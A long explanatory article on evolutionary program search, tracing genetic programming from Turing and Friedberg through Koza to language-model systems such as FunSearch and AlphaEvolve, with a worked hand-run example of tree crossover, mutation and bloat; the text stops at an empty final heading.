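# Evolutionary search for programs, from genetic programming to language models

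## What it means to search for a program by evolution

Evolutionary search for programs is a family of methods for finding a program that nobody knows how to write directly. A computer keeps a collection of programs, makes altered copies of them, runs each copy to get a numerical score, and starts the next round from the better ones. Genetic programming, the older form, alters programs with random edits, while in LLM-driven program search, which dates from about 2022, a large language model writes the new programs. The rest of the loop is much the same in both.

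### A task that is hard to solve and easy to score

Take a square with sides of length 1 and place 26 circles inside it, of any sizes, with no overlaps. How large can the sum of their radii get? *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) states the task formally. An answer is a list of 26 triples $(x_i, y_i, r_i)$, each giving one circle's centre and radius, and the aim is to maximise $\sum r_i$ subject to

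$$r_i > 0, \qquad r_i \le x_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert \ge r_i + r_j .$$

Here $c_i$ is the centre $(x_i, y_i)$. The middle two conditions keep every circle inside the square, and the last keeps each pair from overlapping.

Good packings are hard to guess even for a few circles. For four, the obvious layout is a two-by-two grid of equal circles, whose radii sum to exactly 1. Packomania, an online table of the best known packings, lists a better one, with a sum of 1.006788. It has two touching circles of radius about 0.293 on one diagonal and two smaller ones of about 0.211 in the free corners. For 26 circles, a natural first try is a five-by-five grid with one small extra circle in a gap, for a sum of about 2.541. The best known packing reaches about 2.636, and its layout has no useful symmetry to guess from.

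But a short script can check an answer. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026) gives such a packing to 50 decimal places, treats the decimals as exact fractions, and confirms 429 inequalities by integer arithmetic. Of these, 104 check that each of the 26 circles lies within the four walls, and 325 check that no two circles overlap. The paper does not claim that the packing is optimal. The script can establish that an answer is valid and how good it is, but it can't rule out a better one.

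Many problems are lopsided in this way, and this is the starting point of FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

### Why gradients do not help

One could search over the 78 numbers of a packing directly. Program search looks for a program that outputs them. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of all programs and $F(p)$ for the score that comes from running program $p$. The problem, in the form that Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, give it, is then to find

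$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} F(p).$$

For the circles, $F$ runs $p$, tests the inequalities on its output, and returns the sum of the radii, or zero if any inequality fails.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give a reason to search for programs that produce mathematical objects instead of searching for the objects directly. Many well-structured objects have short descriptions as code, and many different programs produce the same object, so a search over programs favours orderly solutions over messy ones. A program can also do part of the search itself. One circle-packing program in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lays out the circles in staggered rows and then passes their centres and radii to a standard numerical optimiser.

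Numerical optimisers often follow a gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each adjustable quantity increases slightly. A radius can grow by 0.001, but the text of a program can't change by such small amounts, so it has no gradient. For example, the optimiser in the circle-packing program minimises whatever it receives, so the code passes it minus the sum of the radii. Deleting that minus sign leaves a program that runs but shrinks the circles, and deleting a bracket stops it from running.

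Jiang and colleagues add that programs vary in length, so they have no fixed set of coordinates to adjust, and that there is no natural measure of distance between programs. They also note that the score changes abruptly, because it comes from executing code with hard pass-or-fail conditions. The remaining option is to try programs and look at their scores.

### The loop

Evolutionary search organises the trying as follows.

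```
population = a few starting programs, each with its score
repeat
    parents = select from population, favouring high fitness
    child   = vary(parents)         # mutation or crossover
    fitness = evaluator(child)      # run it and score it
    add child and fitness to population, unless it failed
    if the population is too large, drop some candidates
until the budget runs out or the best score is good enough
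return the candidate with the highest fitness
```

*Evolutionary Computing* (Eiben and Schoenauer) gives nearly the same scheme for all evolutionary algorithms, and *EvoMaestro* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with this structure as common to all existing LLM-driven systems. A candidate is one program in the search, together with its score. The population is the set of candidates the search keeps at a given moment. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score, which is called its fitness.

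The starting programs can be poor. Genetic programming usually begins with random ones, while an LLM-driven search tends to begin with a simple program written by the user. Romera-Paredes and colleagues began one search from a function that always returned the same constant.

Selection usually picks parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. Selection pressure is how steeply that likelihood rises with fitness. Weak candidates keep some chance because the best program so far may not lead to anything better. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that if the whole population converges towards copies of one program, the advantage of having a population disappears, but the population still has to be scored.

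Variation makes a new candidate from old ones, either by mutation, which changes one parent, or by crossover, which combines two. A language model replaces random editing at this step.

Evaluation comes next. Eiben and Schoenauer put it at 99% of the computation in most real-world problems, but their figure predates the use of language models in evolutionary search. Calling a language model also takes a lot of computation, and can easily take more than evaluation does when scoring a program takes a fraction of a second.

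Replacement determines which programs the search keeps. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output. Other systems discard very little. EvoX (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds every scored candidate to its database and relies on selection to avoid the bad ones.

The loop stops when it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of candidates, or after a long stretch without improvement. None of these shows that the search has found the best program.

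### How this differs from other kinds of search

Random search is the evolutionary loop without selection. It generates programs independently, scores them and keeps the best, so later attempts don't benefit from earlier ones. The language-model version is independent sampling, which requests many programs from the model separately and keeps the best. Jiang and colleagues note that a single request can already be effective for simple problems.

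Hill climbing keeps one candidate, tries a small change, and accepts the change if the score rises. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate it with a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible but no closed loop of three or four links. The search adds or removes one link at a time until no single change helps. It may then be far from the best network and unable to reach it. A population gives some protection, because a line of programs that scores lower now can overtake the others later. A language model that only edits the current best program is also a hill climber, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it tends to repeat the same kind of edit.

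Gradient training adjusts the numbers inside a model of fixed shape, each by a small amount in the direction that improves the score. Developers train language models this way. In most LLM-driven program search, though, the model's numbers stay frozen, and the text the model receives changes from round to round.

The choice of text therefore matters, and Jiang and colleagues tested how much. They ran a search in the style of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) on five tasks, then replaced the high-scoring programs in the model's input with earlier programs picked at random. The score fell from 2.642 to 1.429 on a black-box optimisation task, and from 0.897 to 0.550 on a task about efficient convolution (a common signal-processing operation). The other three tasks got worse too. When they kept the high-scoring programs but hid the numerical scores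 from the model, the results changed little, to 2.578 and 0.911 on the same two tasks.

Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model good examples, and little from telling it how good they are. The results table gives one figure per setting and no variation between runs, so the small differences are uninformative, but a fall on all five tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

### What a language model is, and what it does here

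A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights) trained on an enormous amount of text, including a lot of code, to predict how a text continues. Given an input text, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the output is complete. Because each draw involves chance, the same prompt can yield a different program each time.

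In program search, the prompt usually contains a description of the task and one or more earlier programs. FunSearch used a very simple prompt. It took two programs from the population, sorted them by score, and named them version 0 and version 1 of the same function. It then added the header of version 2, and the model wrote the body. The published results took around a million samples.

Each variation step has a proposal distribution, which gives the probability of producing each possible new program. Random edits mostly break the program or do nothing useful. A language model trained on a lot of human-written code is far more likely to propose programs that run and resemble something a programmer might try. It can do this without understanding much about the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that their model used little of the problem's context, and regarded it as a source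 of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea.

### Which tasks suit the method

Liang and colleagues give two conditions. The solution must be expressible as a program that a computer can run, and a computer must be able to score it automatically and safely with a reasonably reliable metric. An essay that only a human reader can judge fails the second condition, as does a drug candidate that needs weeks of laboratory testing.

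Scoring also has to be fast enough for the number of candidates. A million evaluations at one second each would take one processor about twelve days. At 20 minutes each, the limit Georgiev and colleagues list for FunSearch, they would take 38 years, or about three months on the 150 parallel evaluators FunSearch typically uses. According to the same comparison, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so its evaluations can last hours.

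The score should reflect partial progress. The sum of radii does this in the 26-circle problem, where Liu and colleagues list 2.634 as the best human result, 2.635 for AlphaEvolve and 2.636 for EvoX. A search can build on gains that small. Romera-Paredes and colleagues said theorem proving was a poor fit for FunSearch because they saw no clear way to give a proof attempt an informative enough score. Sometimes the user can design a more informative score. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues got better and faster results from a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders than from a count of the touching cylinders.

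The evaluator's score has to be trustworthy, because the search favors programs that score higher even if they game the metric, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure.

The method can still fail on a task that meets all these conditions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every $d$, the running total of every $d$-th term stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. The evaluator was automatic and gave partial credit for near misses. AlphaEvolve reached length 200 before its progress slowed, and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences.

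A specialised method, where one exists, will often beat evolutionary search. Eiben and Schoenauer call it a mistake to compete with good numerical methods on the problems those methods can handle, and a newer case supports this. The task was to split 460!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 460, into 460 factors with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the smallest factor from an earlier 135 to 138. Integer programming, an established exact technique, later found the optimum of 141.

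### What the user has to decide

Someone has to set up the loop before it can run by itself. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took them up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the same system, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. The difference is probably due at least partly to the problems, since most of those that Georgiev and colleagues chose could be restated as bounds on a numerical quantity. In either case the user has to settle five things, which for the circles are as follows.

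1. What the search covers: whether programs print coordinates or hunt for them, and which parts of the code may change.
2. How new candidates arise from old ones: by random edits or by a language model, and in the latter case with what in the prompt.
3. Which candidates survive and become parents.
4. How the evaluator scores a candidate, including how much overlap between circles it tolerates as rounding error and what an invalid packing earns.
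5. How to check the winning packing afterwards, for instance by testing all 429 inequalities again in exact arithmetic.

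## How the method developed, from Turing to language models

### Random changes to machine code

The proposal to evolve programs is almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Finding a good child program would take trial and error, which he compared to evolution. The program's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. But computers had no general way to trace weaknesses and devise fixes, and for the next seventy years most evolutionary searches relied on random changes.

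In 1958, Friedberg tried making random changes to programs on a simulated computer with a very simple instruction set. Each program had 64 instructions. A typical task was to read two bits from storage and write a 1 in a given place if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise. The learning procedure ran many programs and recorded only whether each one succeeded. At each of the 64 locations, it came to favour the instruction that had most often been there when a program succeeded.

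It did solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as drawing whole programs at random would have.

Learning from results could be worse than ignoring them for two reasons. First, the procedure changed only one instruction at a time. Nearly all programs fail, so a small change to a failing program usually gives another failing program that is almost the same, while a random draw gives a new one each time. Second, an instruction is useful only in combination with others. If a program works because of five instructions together, the success record of each one separately is a poor guide to which to keep.

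Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) described an improved version in *A Learning Machine*. They compared it with machines that did not score individual instructions, and concluded that scoring can help. This evidence is weak, because the improved machine was still slightly worse than chance, even with some useful instructions supplied at the start. The changes may have helped mainly by making the search take larger and more random steps, which would bring it closer to chance anyway. The researchers had clearer success when they split a problem into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty, but that experiment did not score instructions.

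Lawrence Fogel avoided both difficulties in the 1960s by evolving finite-state machines, which are simpler than machine code. A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a table gives the output symbol and next state for each combination of state and input symbol. Fogel used these machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence, so a machine that was right 60% of the time could score higher than one that was right 50%. He used mutation without crossover. Each mutation changed an entry in the table, or added or removed a state, and always produced a machine that ran.

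This was arguably the first successful evolutionary search for programs, but the programs were very limited. A machine with a fixed number of states can't count without limit, so it can't, for example, multiply arbitrarily large numbers.

### Combining programs without breaking them

John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) set out the genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of strings of symbols, usually of fixed length. Its main addition was crossover. In the simplest version, the algorithm cuts two parent strings at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Crossover can change many symbols at once, and it partly addresses Friedberg's second difficulty. The algorithm doesn't need to identify which group of symbols produced a high score, because strings that contain a helpful group have more offspring, and many of the offspring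 inherit the group intact.

Strings are better suited to lists of settings than to programs, because cutting two programs at an arbitrary character and joining the pieces almost always produces a program that does not run. One solution was the classifier system, a program made of if-then rules that the search can add, remove or recombine. Holland and Reitman built the first one in 1978 and tested it on mazes, as Zhou describes in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms* (1985). It solved a large maze much faster when it started with rules it had learned on a small, similar one.

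Another way was to store a program as a tree, with each operation's inputs as its branches. A search can then replace a whole branch with another, and the program will still run. In 1981 Richard Forsyth evolved small program trees to classify crime-scene evidence for the UK Home Office.

Cramer's *A Representation for the Adaptive Generation of Simple Sequential Programs* (1985) applied the idea to programs with variables and loops. His language had five operations: add one to a variable, set a variable to zero, copy a variable, run two statements in order, and repeat a statement the number of times given by a variable. It had no way to jump to another part of the program, so every program eventually stopped. These operations were enough for multiplication, which the following program does by counting.

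```
set v5 to 0
repeat v3 times:
    repeat v4 times:
        add 1 to v5
```

Cramer's first version stored each program as a flat list of whole numbers, which it read three at a time. Almost any list gave a valid program. But the meaning of a number depended on its position, so a useful piece of code changed meaning if crossover moved it one place to the right. According to a 1989 textbook by David Goldberg, cited in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer*, Cramer gave up on this version after limited experiments. The second version stored the same programs as trees, and crossover exchanged whole branches between parents.

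The scoring also had to change. Friedberg's scoring distinguished only success from failure, while Cramer gave partial credit in four steps. A program earned a little credit if any variable changed, more if an output depended on an input, still more if an input divided the output exactly, and the most if the output was the product of the two inputs. Cramer says he arrived at this scheme "after much experimentation".

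With a population of 50 and a limit of 30 generations, the search produced multiplication programs 72% more often than control runs without partial credit. That figure is hard to interpret because Cramer does not say how many runs he made or how many succeeded. He also remarks that the control runs show how difficult it is *not* to produce multiplication in this language. The choice of language therefore probably explains much of the success, and it was unclear whether the method would work for anything else.

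John Koza, who had studied at the University of Michigan, where Holland taught, showed that it did. He filed a patent application on evolving tree-shaped programs in 1988 and published a conference paper in 1989. His 834-page book *Genetic Programming* followed in 1992. He meant it for sceptics who knew that a single misplaced comma can stop a program from working and doubted that random changes could produce a good one. Over about five years, his group had solved 81 problems from artificial intelligence and machine learning, many of which had previously been tackled with their own specialised methods. Koza restated each problem as a search for a program and used the same technique for all 81.

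Goldberg suggested the name "genetic programming", and the field grew quickly after the book came out. The Genetic Programming Bibliography now lists 15,000 references.

### What genetic programming achieved by its own measure

Most of the 81 problems were benchmarks with known answers. To show that the method could do more, Koza and his colleagues defined a "human-competitive" result as one that meets at least one of eight criteria. For example, a result qualifies if it matches or improves on a patented invention, or if it would be publishable as a new scientific result regardless of whether a computer produced it. It also qualifies if it is at least as good as the latest human solution to a problem that people have solved progressively better, or if it is competitive in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

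In a 2010 survey, Koza counted at least 76 human-competitive results from genetic programming, including electrical circuits, antennas, optical lenses, sorting networks and quantum computing circuits. Koza also provides the prize money for the Humies, which have been awarded annually since 2004 for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary computation.

The list is good evidence that evolutionary search can produce designs that experts take seriously. It is weaker evidence about how often the method works, because it leaves out failed attempts. The criteria also vary a lot in difficulty. A result can qualify by reinventing a circuit that someone patented decades ago or by beating the best current solution to a hard open problem. Many of the results are designs for physical objects. In those cases the evolved program is typically a short set of instructions for building a circuit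 or an antenna, quite unlike the software that a programmer writes.

### Why large programs stayed out of reach

Friedberg's machine had failed several hundred thousand times before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks available. Suppose a random search needs $N = 300{,}000$ attempts on average for such a task. If a program has to do $k$ unrelated tasks of this kind, and scores nothing until all of them work, the search needs about

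$$N^k$$

attempts. For two tasks that is 90 billion, which a computer testing a million programs per second would get through in about 25 hours. For three tasks it would need more than 850 years. Faster hardware therefore helps surprisingly little.

With partial credit, the search needs only about $kN$ attempts, or 900,000 for three tasks, provided that the score rises whenever one more task works and later edits leave the finished parts alone. But someone has to design a score that rises this way. Cramer had to experiment a lot to find one for multiplication, and for a text editor or a web browser it is hard to say what the first thousand steps that earn credit would be. Random edits can also break the finished parts, because they are as likely to hit working code as any other code.

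Koza's main response was to let the search evolve subroutines, pieces of code that the rest of the program can reuse, so that the search has to discover a useful piece only once. He later added operations that create and delete subroutines during the run. He took this idea from biology, where an accidental second copy of a gene can change while the first keeps its original function. Subroutines save work on problems with a lot of repetition, but the search still has to find each one by random editing, without drawing on what programmers already know.

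Evolved programs also tend to grow longer without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Bloated programs can soon use up the available memory and processing time. The usual remedy is to limit program size, which prevents the search from producing large programs.

### Starting from code that works

If a large program is too hard to evolve from scratch, genetic improvement can start from an existing one. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* (2025), an essay by an academic who works on evolutionary algorithms, describes genetic improvement as using genetic programming to patch existing programs so that they work better.

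The best-known early example is GenProg, which Stephanie Forrest, Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and ThanhVu Nguyen introduced in 2009 to repair bugs automatically. It takes a buggy program, a test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that the program passes. It then evolves small edits, which delete a statement or copy one from elsewhere in the program, and scores each edited version by the tests it passes. The search concentrates on the parts of the program that run during the failing test.

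This makes the search far easier because most of the program is already right, the tests give some partial credit, and the copied statements are at least code that a person wrote for some purpose. In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, at about $8 of computing each. Many of these repairs later turned out to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

GenProg can only rearrange what is there, however. If a repair needs a line that occurs nowhere in the program, GenProg can't write it.

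### Language models as the source of changes

A language model can write that missing line. Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI used such a model in an evolutionary search in *Evolution through Large Models* (June 2022). They trained models on programmers' edits, each with the note that explained it, so that the models could change a program as a programmer might. They tested the search by having it write Python programs that build simple virtual robots able to move across the ground. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, even though the models had not seen this kind of task in their original training.

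FunSearch followed in December 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used an existing code model without training it further, and reported new results on open mathematical problems, so the method was now useful to people outside the field. But FunSearch needed about a million samples, which took a lot of computation.

Two systems from early 2024 tried to get more out of each request to the model. Evolution of Heuristics, which Fei Liu and colleagues presented in January, keeps a short plain-language description alongside each program, and the model revises both. They reported better results than FunSearch's on a bin-packing problem (fitting items that arrive one by one into as few bins as possible), with only a few thousand requests. ReEvo, which Haoran Ye and colleagues released in February, asks a model to compare a better program with a worse one and suggest what might explain the difference,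 then includes that explanation in the next prompt. This is fairly close to Turing's idea of tracing a weakness to its cause, although the model's explanation can be wrong.

FunSearch evolved a single short function at a time. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in May 2025, can edit whole files of code.

*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* describes AlphaEvolve as a genetic programming system that uses a language model to create and modify programs, which others had been doing for some time. Evolutionary algorithms had also been beating human solutions for years, as the Humies show, so the essay does not count doing so again as a contribution in itself. It does credit the language model with adding knowledge of how people have approached similar problems. This history seems right, but the essay may understate the practical difference. Before language models, users could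 not give a genetic programming system a long program in an ordinary programming language and expect sensible changes throughout.

The essay's main concern is that a model trained on human solutions will keep proposing human solutions. Selection works against this tendency, but the essay leaves open how far selection can overcome it, and suggests that searches will probably still need some traditional random mutation to get much further.

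Google described AlphaEvolve in detail but did not release its code, so other people wrote open versions. Asankhaya Sharma started OpenEvolve within days of the announcement, and users can run it with a language model on their own computers. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, appeared in September 2025 and focuses on using fewer samples. Sakana reported that it matched the best results for the 26-circle problem with about 150 samples. CodeEvolve, another open system, followed in October.

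Google began to offer AlphaEvolve itself to selected customers soon afterwards. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced the private preview on December 9, 2025. Google opened the service to all Google Cloud customers on July 9, 2026, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026). Beyer writes that the customer supplies a baseline algorithm and a set of goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for a better algorithm. So the commercial product starts from working code, as genetic improvement does.

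## A classical genetic programming run, step by step

A reader can follow a run of tree-based genetic programming by hand if the task is small enough. Suppose the goal is to find a formula that matches $x^2+x+1$ at four points.

| $x$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The evaluator contains these numbers but not the formula. It runs each program at the four values of $x$ and adds up the absolute differences between the outputs and the targets. This total is the program's error, so lower is better. A system that maximises fitness can use minus the error instead.

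### The parts a program can contain

The user first chooses a function set and a terminal set. Functions, here +, − and ×, are operations that take inputs. Terminals, here $x$ and the number 1, take no inputs and sit at the ends of branches. The search can only reach programs built from these two sets, so they need to be able to express a solution. For example, no finite tree built from whole numbers, $x$ and the four arithmetic operations equals $e^x$, so a search using them could only approximate it.

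The sets also need a property called closure, which means that every possible combination of parts must run. One requirement is that each function accept the output of any other, because random changes will eventually connect them. A comparison such as $a<b$ breaks this rule because it returns true or false, which can't be added to a number. One solution is to use a function of four numbers that returns $c$ if $a<b$ and $d$ otherwise. Another is strongly typed genetic programming, in which every function has declared input and output types and variation only connects matching types.

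Second, no operation may crash. Division fails when the divisor is zero, so many systems use a "protected" division that returns 1 in that case. The user could instead let such programs fail and give them a very bad score. But if most programs fail, most have nearly the same score, which leaves few differences in score to select on.

### The first programs

The computer builds the random starting trees from the top down. The *full* method picks only functions until it reaches a depth limit, then only terminals, so all branches end at the same depth. The *grow* method picks from both functions and terminals until it reaches the limit, so some branches can end early. With three functions and two terminals, each choice in the grow method has a 40% chance of ending its branch, so 40% of the trees are a single leaf. If there are many more terminals than functions, the grow method produces almost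 only very short trees.

Koza combined the two methods in *ramped half-and-half*. Each method creates half the population, using a range of depth limits, commonly 2 to 6, so the trees vary in size and shape.

A real population usually has at least 500 programs, but four are enough here.

```
    +             *              +              -
   / \           / \            / \            / \
  x   1         x   x          *   1          x   1
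                              / \
                             x   x

   x+1           x·x           x·x+1           x-1
 error 6       error 6        error 4        error 14
```

The third program, for instance, outputs 2, 1, 2 and 5. These differ from the targets by 1, 0, 1 and 2, for a total error of 4.

Random guessing would also solve this task fairly soon. Of the 432 full trees of depth 2, four represent $x\cdot x+(x+1)$, so the full method would find the target about once in 108 attempts. But there are about 560,000 full trees at depth 3 and 940 billion at depth 4, so guessing becomes impractical for larger formulas.

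### Fifteen possible children

Selection now picks two parents, often by tournament, which means drawing a few programs at random and taking the best. Suppose it picks $x\cdot x+1$ and $x+1$. Subtree crossover chooses a random node in a copy of the first parent and replaces it, along with everything under it, with a copy of a random subtree from the second parent. In the example below, brackets mark the chosen nodes.

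```
 first parent      second parent          child

      +                 [+]                 +
     / \                / \               /   \
    *  [1]             x   1             *     +
   / \                                  / \   / \
  x   x                                x   x x   1

   error 4            error 6            error 0
```

The child is $x\cdot x+(x+1)$, which matches the target everywhere. The first parent has five nodes and the second has three, so if every node is equally likely, this exact swap has probability

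$$\frac15\times\frac13=\frac1{15}.$$

The errors of all 15 possible children are as follows.

| Part removed from $x\cdot x+1$ | $x+1$ inserted | $x$ inserted | 1 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| $x\cdot x$ | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Left $x$ | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Right $x$ | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Three swaps give a perfect program, because $(x+1)\cdot x+1$ equals $x^2+x+1$, so the chance of success with these parents is 1 in 5. Seven swaps increase the error. For example, replacing $x\cdot x$ with 1 gives $1+1$, which outputs 2 everywhere and has an error of 8. The other five leave the error at 4, and three of those reproduce the first parent.

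This table describes a proposal distribution. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) treats crossover as a uniform draw from all the trees it can produce. Here the swaps, rather than the resulting trees, are equally likely, so crossover returns the unchanged parent three times as often as $x\cdot x+(x+1)$.

Choosing nodes uniformly often makes only a small change to a larger tree. If all functions take two inputs, more than half the nodes are leaves, so more than a quarter of crossovers replace one leaf with another. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) notes that many children then differ from a parent by a single leaf. To make this less common, Koza chose a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10% of the time. In this example, however, that lowers the chance of a perfect child from 20% to 9%, because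 all three successful swaps remove a leaf.

The result of crossover also depends on the second parent. If it is $x-1$ instead of $x+1$, replacing the leaf 1 with the whole second parent gives $x\cdot x+(x-1)$. This child is 2 too low at every point, so its error is 8, twice the first parent's. But changing the child's minus sign to a plus gives the target, while no single-node change to the first parent does.

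The run stops when a program reaches error 0, but that only shows that the program matches the target at four points. Adding $(x+1)\cdot x\cdot(x-1)\cdot(x-2)$ to the formula would keep the error at 0, since this product is zero at all four points, but the result would be wrong almost everywhere else.

### Mutation

Subtree mutation replaces a random subtree of the parent with a newly generated one. Point mutation replaces one node with another that takes the same number of inputs, for example changing the minus sign above to a plus. Hoist mutation replaces the program with one of its own subtrees, so the child is never larger than the parent. Applied to $x\cdot x+1$, it might return $x\cdot x$, which raises the error from 4 to 6.

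Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of new programs and mutation about 1%, while most of the rest are unchanged copies. These proportions vary a lot in practice. *Applying Dynamic Training-Subset Selection Methods Using Genetic Programming for Forecasting Implied Volatility* (2020) used crossover for about 60%, subtree mutation for 20%, and two other kinds of mutation for 10% each.

### Whether crossover combines good parts

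The usual argument for crossover on trees, like Holland's for strings, is that selection spreads programs with useful parts, called building blocks, and crossover combines those parts. The perfect child above seems to be a good example, since it got $x\cdot x$ from one parent and $x+1$ from the other.

But a random tree could have supplied $x+1$ too. Suppose subtree mutation generates its new subtree by the grow method with a depth limit of 1. It produces $x+1$ or $1+x$ with probability 1/10, and three of the five places in $x\cdot x+1$ can use it, so the chance of a perfect child is

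$$\frac35\times\frac1{10}=6\%.$$

Crossover had a 20% chance only because the second parent was $x+1$, the one program of the four in the population that could supply the missing part. If the second parent were equally likely to be any of the four, crossover's chance would be 5%, slightly less than mutation's. Crossover therefore helps only if selection picks partners with useful parts often enough.

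In larger trees, a useful part can also lose its value when it moves. The subtree $x+1$ completes the formula in three of the five places, but in the other two it replaces needed code. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) looked for good parts in populations of 500 that had evolved for thousands of generations. The trees had several hundred thousand nodes, but on average each contained fewer than a handful of subtrees that reached the maximum score on their own, so crossover had almost no chance of picking one. This test is strict, though, because a part can be useful without solving the whole problem, as $x\cdot x$ and $x+1$ are in the example.

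A more direct test replaces the second parent with a newly generated random tree and leaves the rest of crossover unchanged. Researchers call this "headless chicken" crossover. It is a large mutation, so if ordinary crossover does no better, its success probably doesn't come from combining parts of two good parents. *Comparing subtree crossover with macromutation* (Angeline, 1997) extended this comparison to program trees.

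Other comparisons of crossover with mutation have only modestly supported crossover. In 1997, Harries and Smith made 58,100 runs on problems that included fitting a polynomial and steering a simulated ant along a trail. According to Langdon's summary, they found that mutation was generally good at hill climbing. *A Comparison of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, by Luke and Spector, reported data equivalent to about 12,000 typical runs that same year, and suggested that the better choice depends on the problem and the details of the system. Later researchers tuned the settings for each method separately before comparing the two, and crossover still did not significantly outperform mutation on most of the problems they examined.

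*Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) reports contrary evidence. It compared a crossover designed for small networks of logic units with its headless chicken version, and the real crossover did better on both tasks tested. The result may not carry over to swapping subtrees at random, because the programs were graphs and the crossover was designed for them.

On many problems, subtree crossover seems to behave much like a large mutation, except that its new material comes from programs that have survived selection. That material is sometimes better than random code, and the headless chicken test is an easy way to check whether it is.

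### Programs that grow without improving

Bloat uses up memory and processing time, makes programs hard to read, and can make variation less effective. In one population in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, every program had the maximum score by generation 312, so later growth could not have improved the scores.

On average, subtree crossover removes as much code as it inserts. If it treats both parents alike and is the only source of variation, the expected average size in the next generation is

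$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}]=\sum_{\ell}\ell\,p_t(\ell),$$

where $\mu_{t+1}$ is that average and $p_t(\ell)$ is the probability that selection picks a parent with $\ell$ nodes. The four starting programs have 3, 3, 5 and 3 nodes, an average of 3.5. If selection picks the five-node program 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, the expected average rises to 3.8. Growth must therefore come from selection favouring larger programs.

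This growth is reasonable at first, since the target needs more nodes than any starting program has. The reason programs keep growing after scores stop improving is less obvious, and *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists five theories.

One theory is that useless code protects a program's offspring. Adding $(x-x)\cdot T$ to the perfect seven-node program, where $T$ is any tree of 100 nodes, doesn't change its score, because the added term is always zero. The program now has 112 nodes, and 89% of random changes fall inside $T$, where they have no effect. Most of its children are therefore perfect too, whereas almost any change to the seven-node version does damage.

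One theory is that programs grow because useless code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees. When crossover replaces one of these with a subtree of average size, the child is longer and scores the same. Another theory is that there are more long programs than short ones with any given score, so a search drifts towards them. The last is that crossover makes many tiny programs, nearly all of them bad, and the average size rises as selection discards them. Several of these effects may operate in the same run.

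Program size is often limited by capping tree depth, traditionally at 17. When a child exceeds the limit, many systems copy its parent into the next generation instead, but this gives extra copies to the parents nearest the limit, which gradually fill the population. It is better to give the child the worst possible score or to try again with different crossover points.

Parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty for size, so selection uses

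$$f(p)-c\,\ell(p)$$

where $f(p)$ is the fitness of program $p$, $\ell(p)$ is its number of nodes, and $c$ is a constant that the user chooses. The choice is delicate. With minus the error as fitness and $c=1.5$, the perfect seven-node program gets −10.5, while the single leaf 1, with an error of 8, gets −9.5. The search would then prefer a program that ignores its input.

A gentler version prefers the smaller of two programs only when their fitness is equal. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes this method and an alternative that treats fitness and size as separate goals. The tie-break never rejects a fitter program for being long, but it has little effect when exact ties are rare. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) points out that useless code can also enter alongside an improvement, because the child then wins on fitness whatever its size.

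### Small edits with large effects

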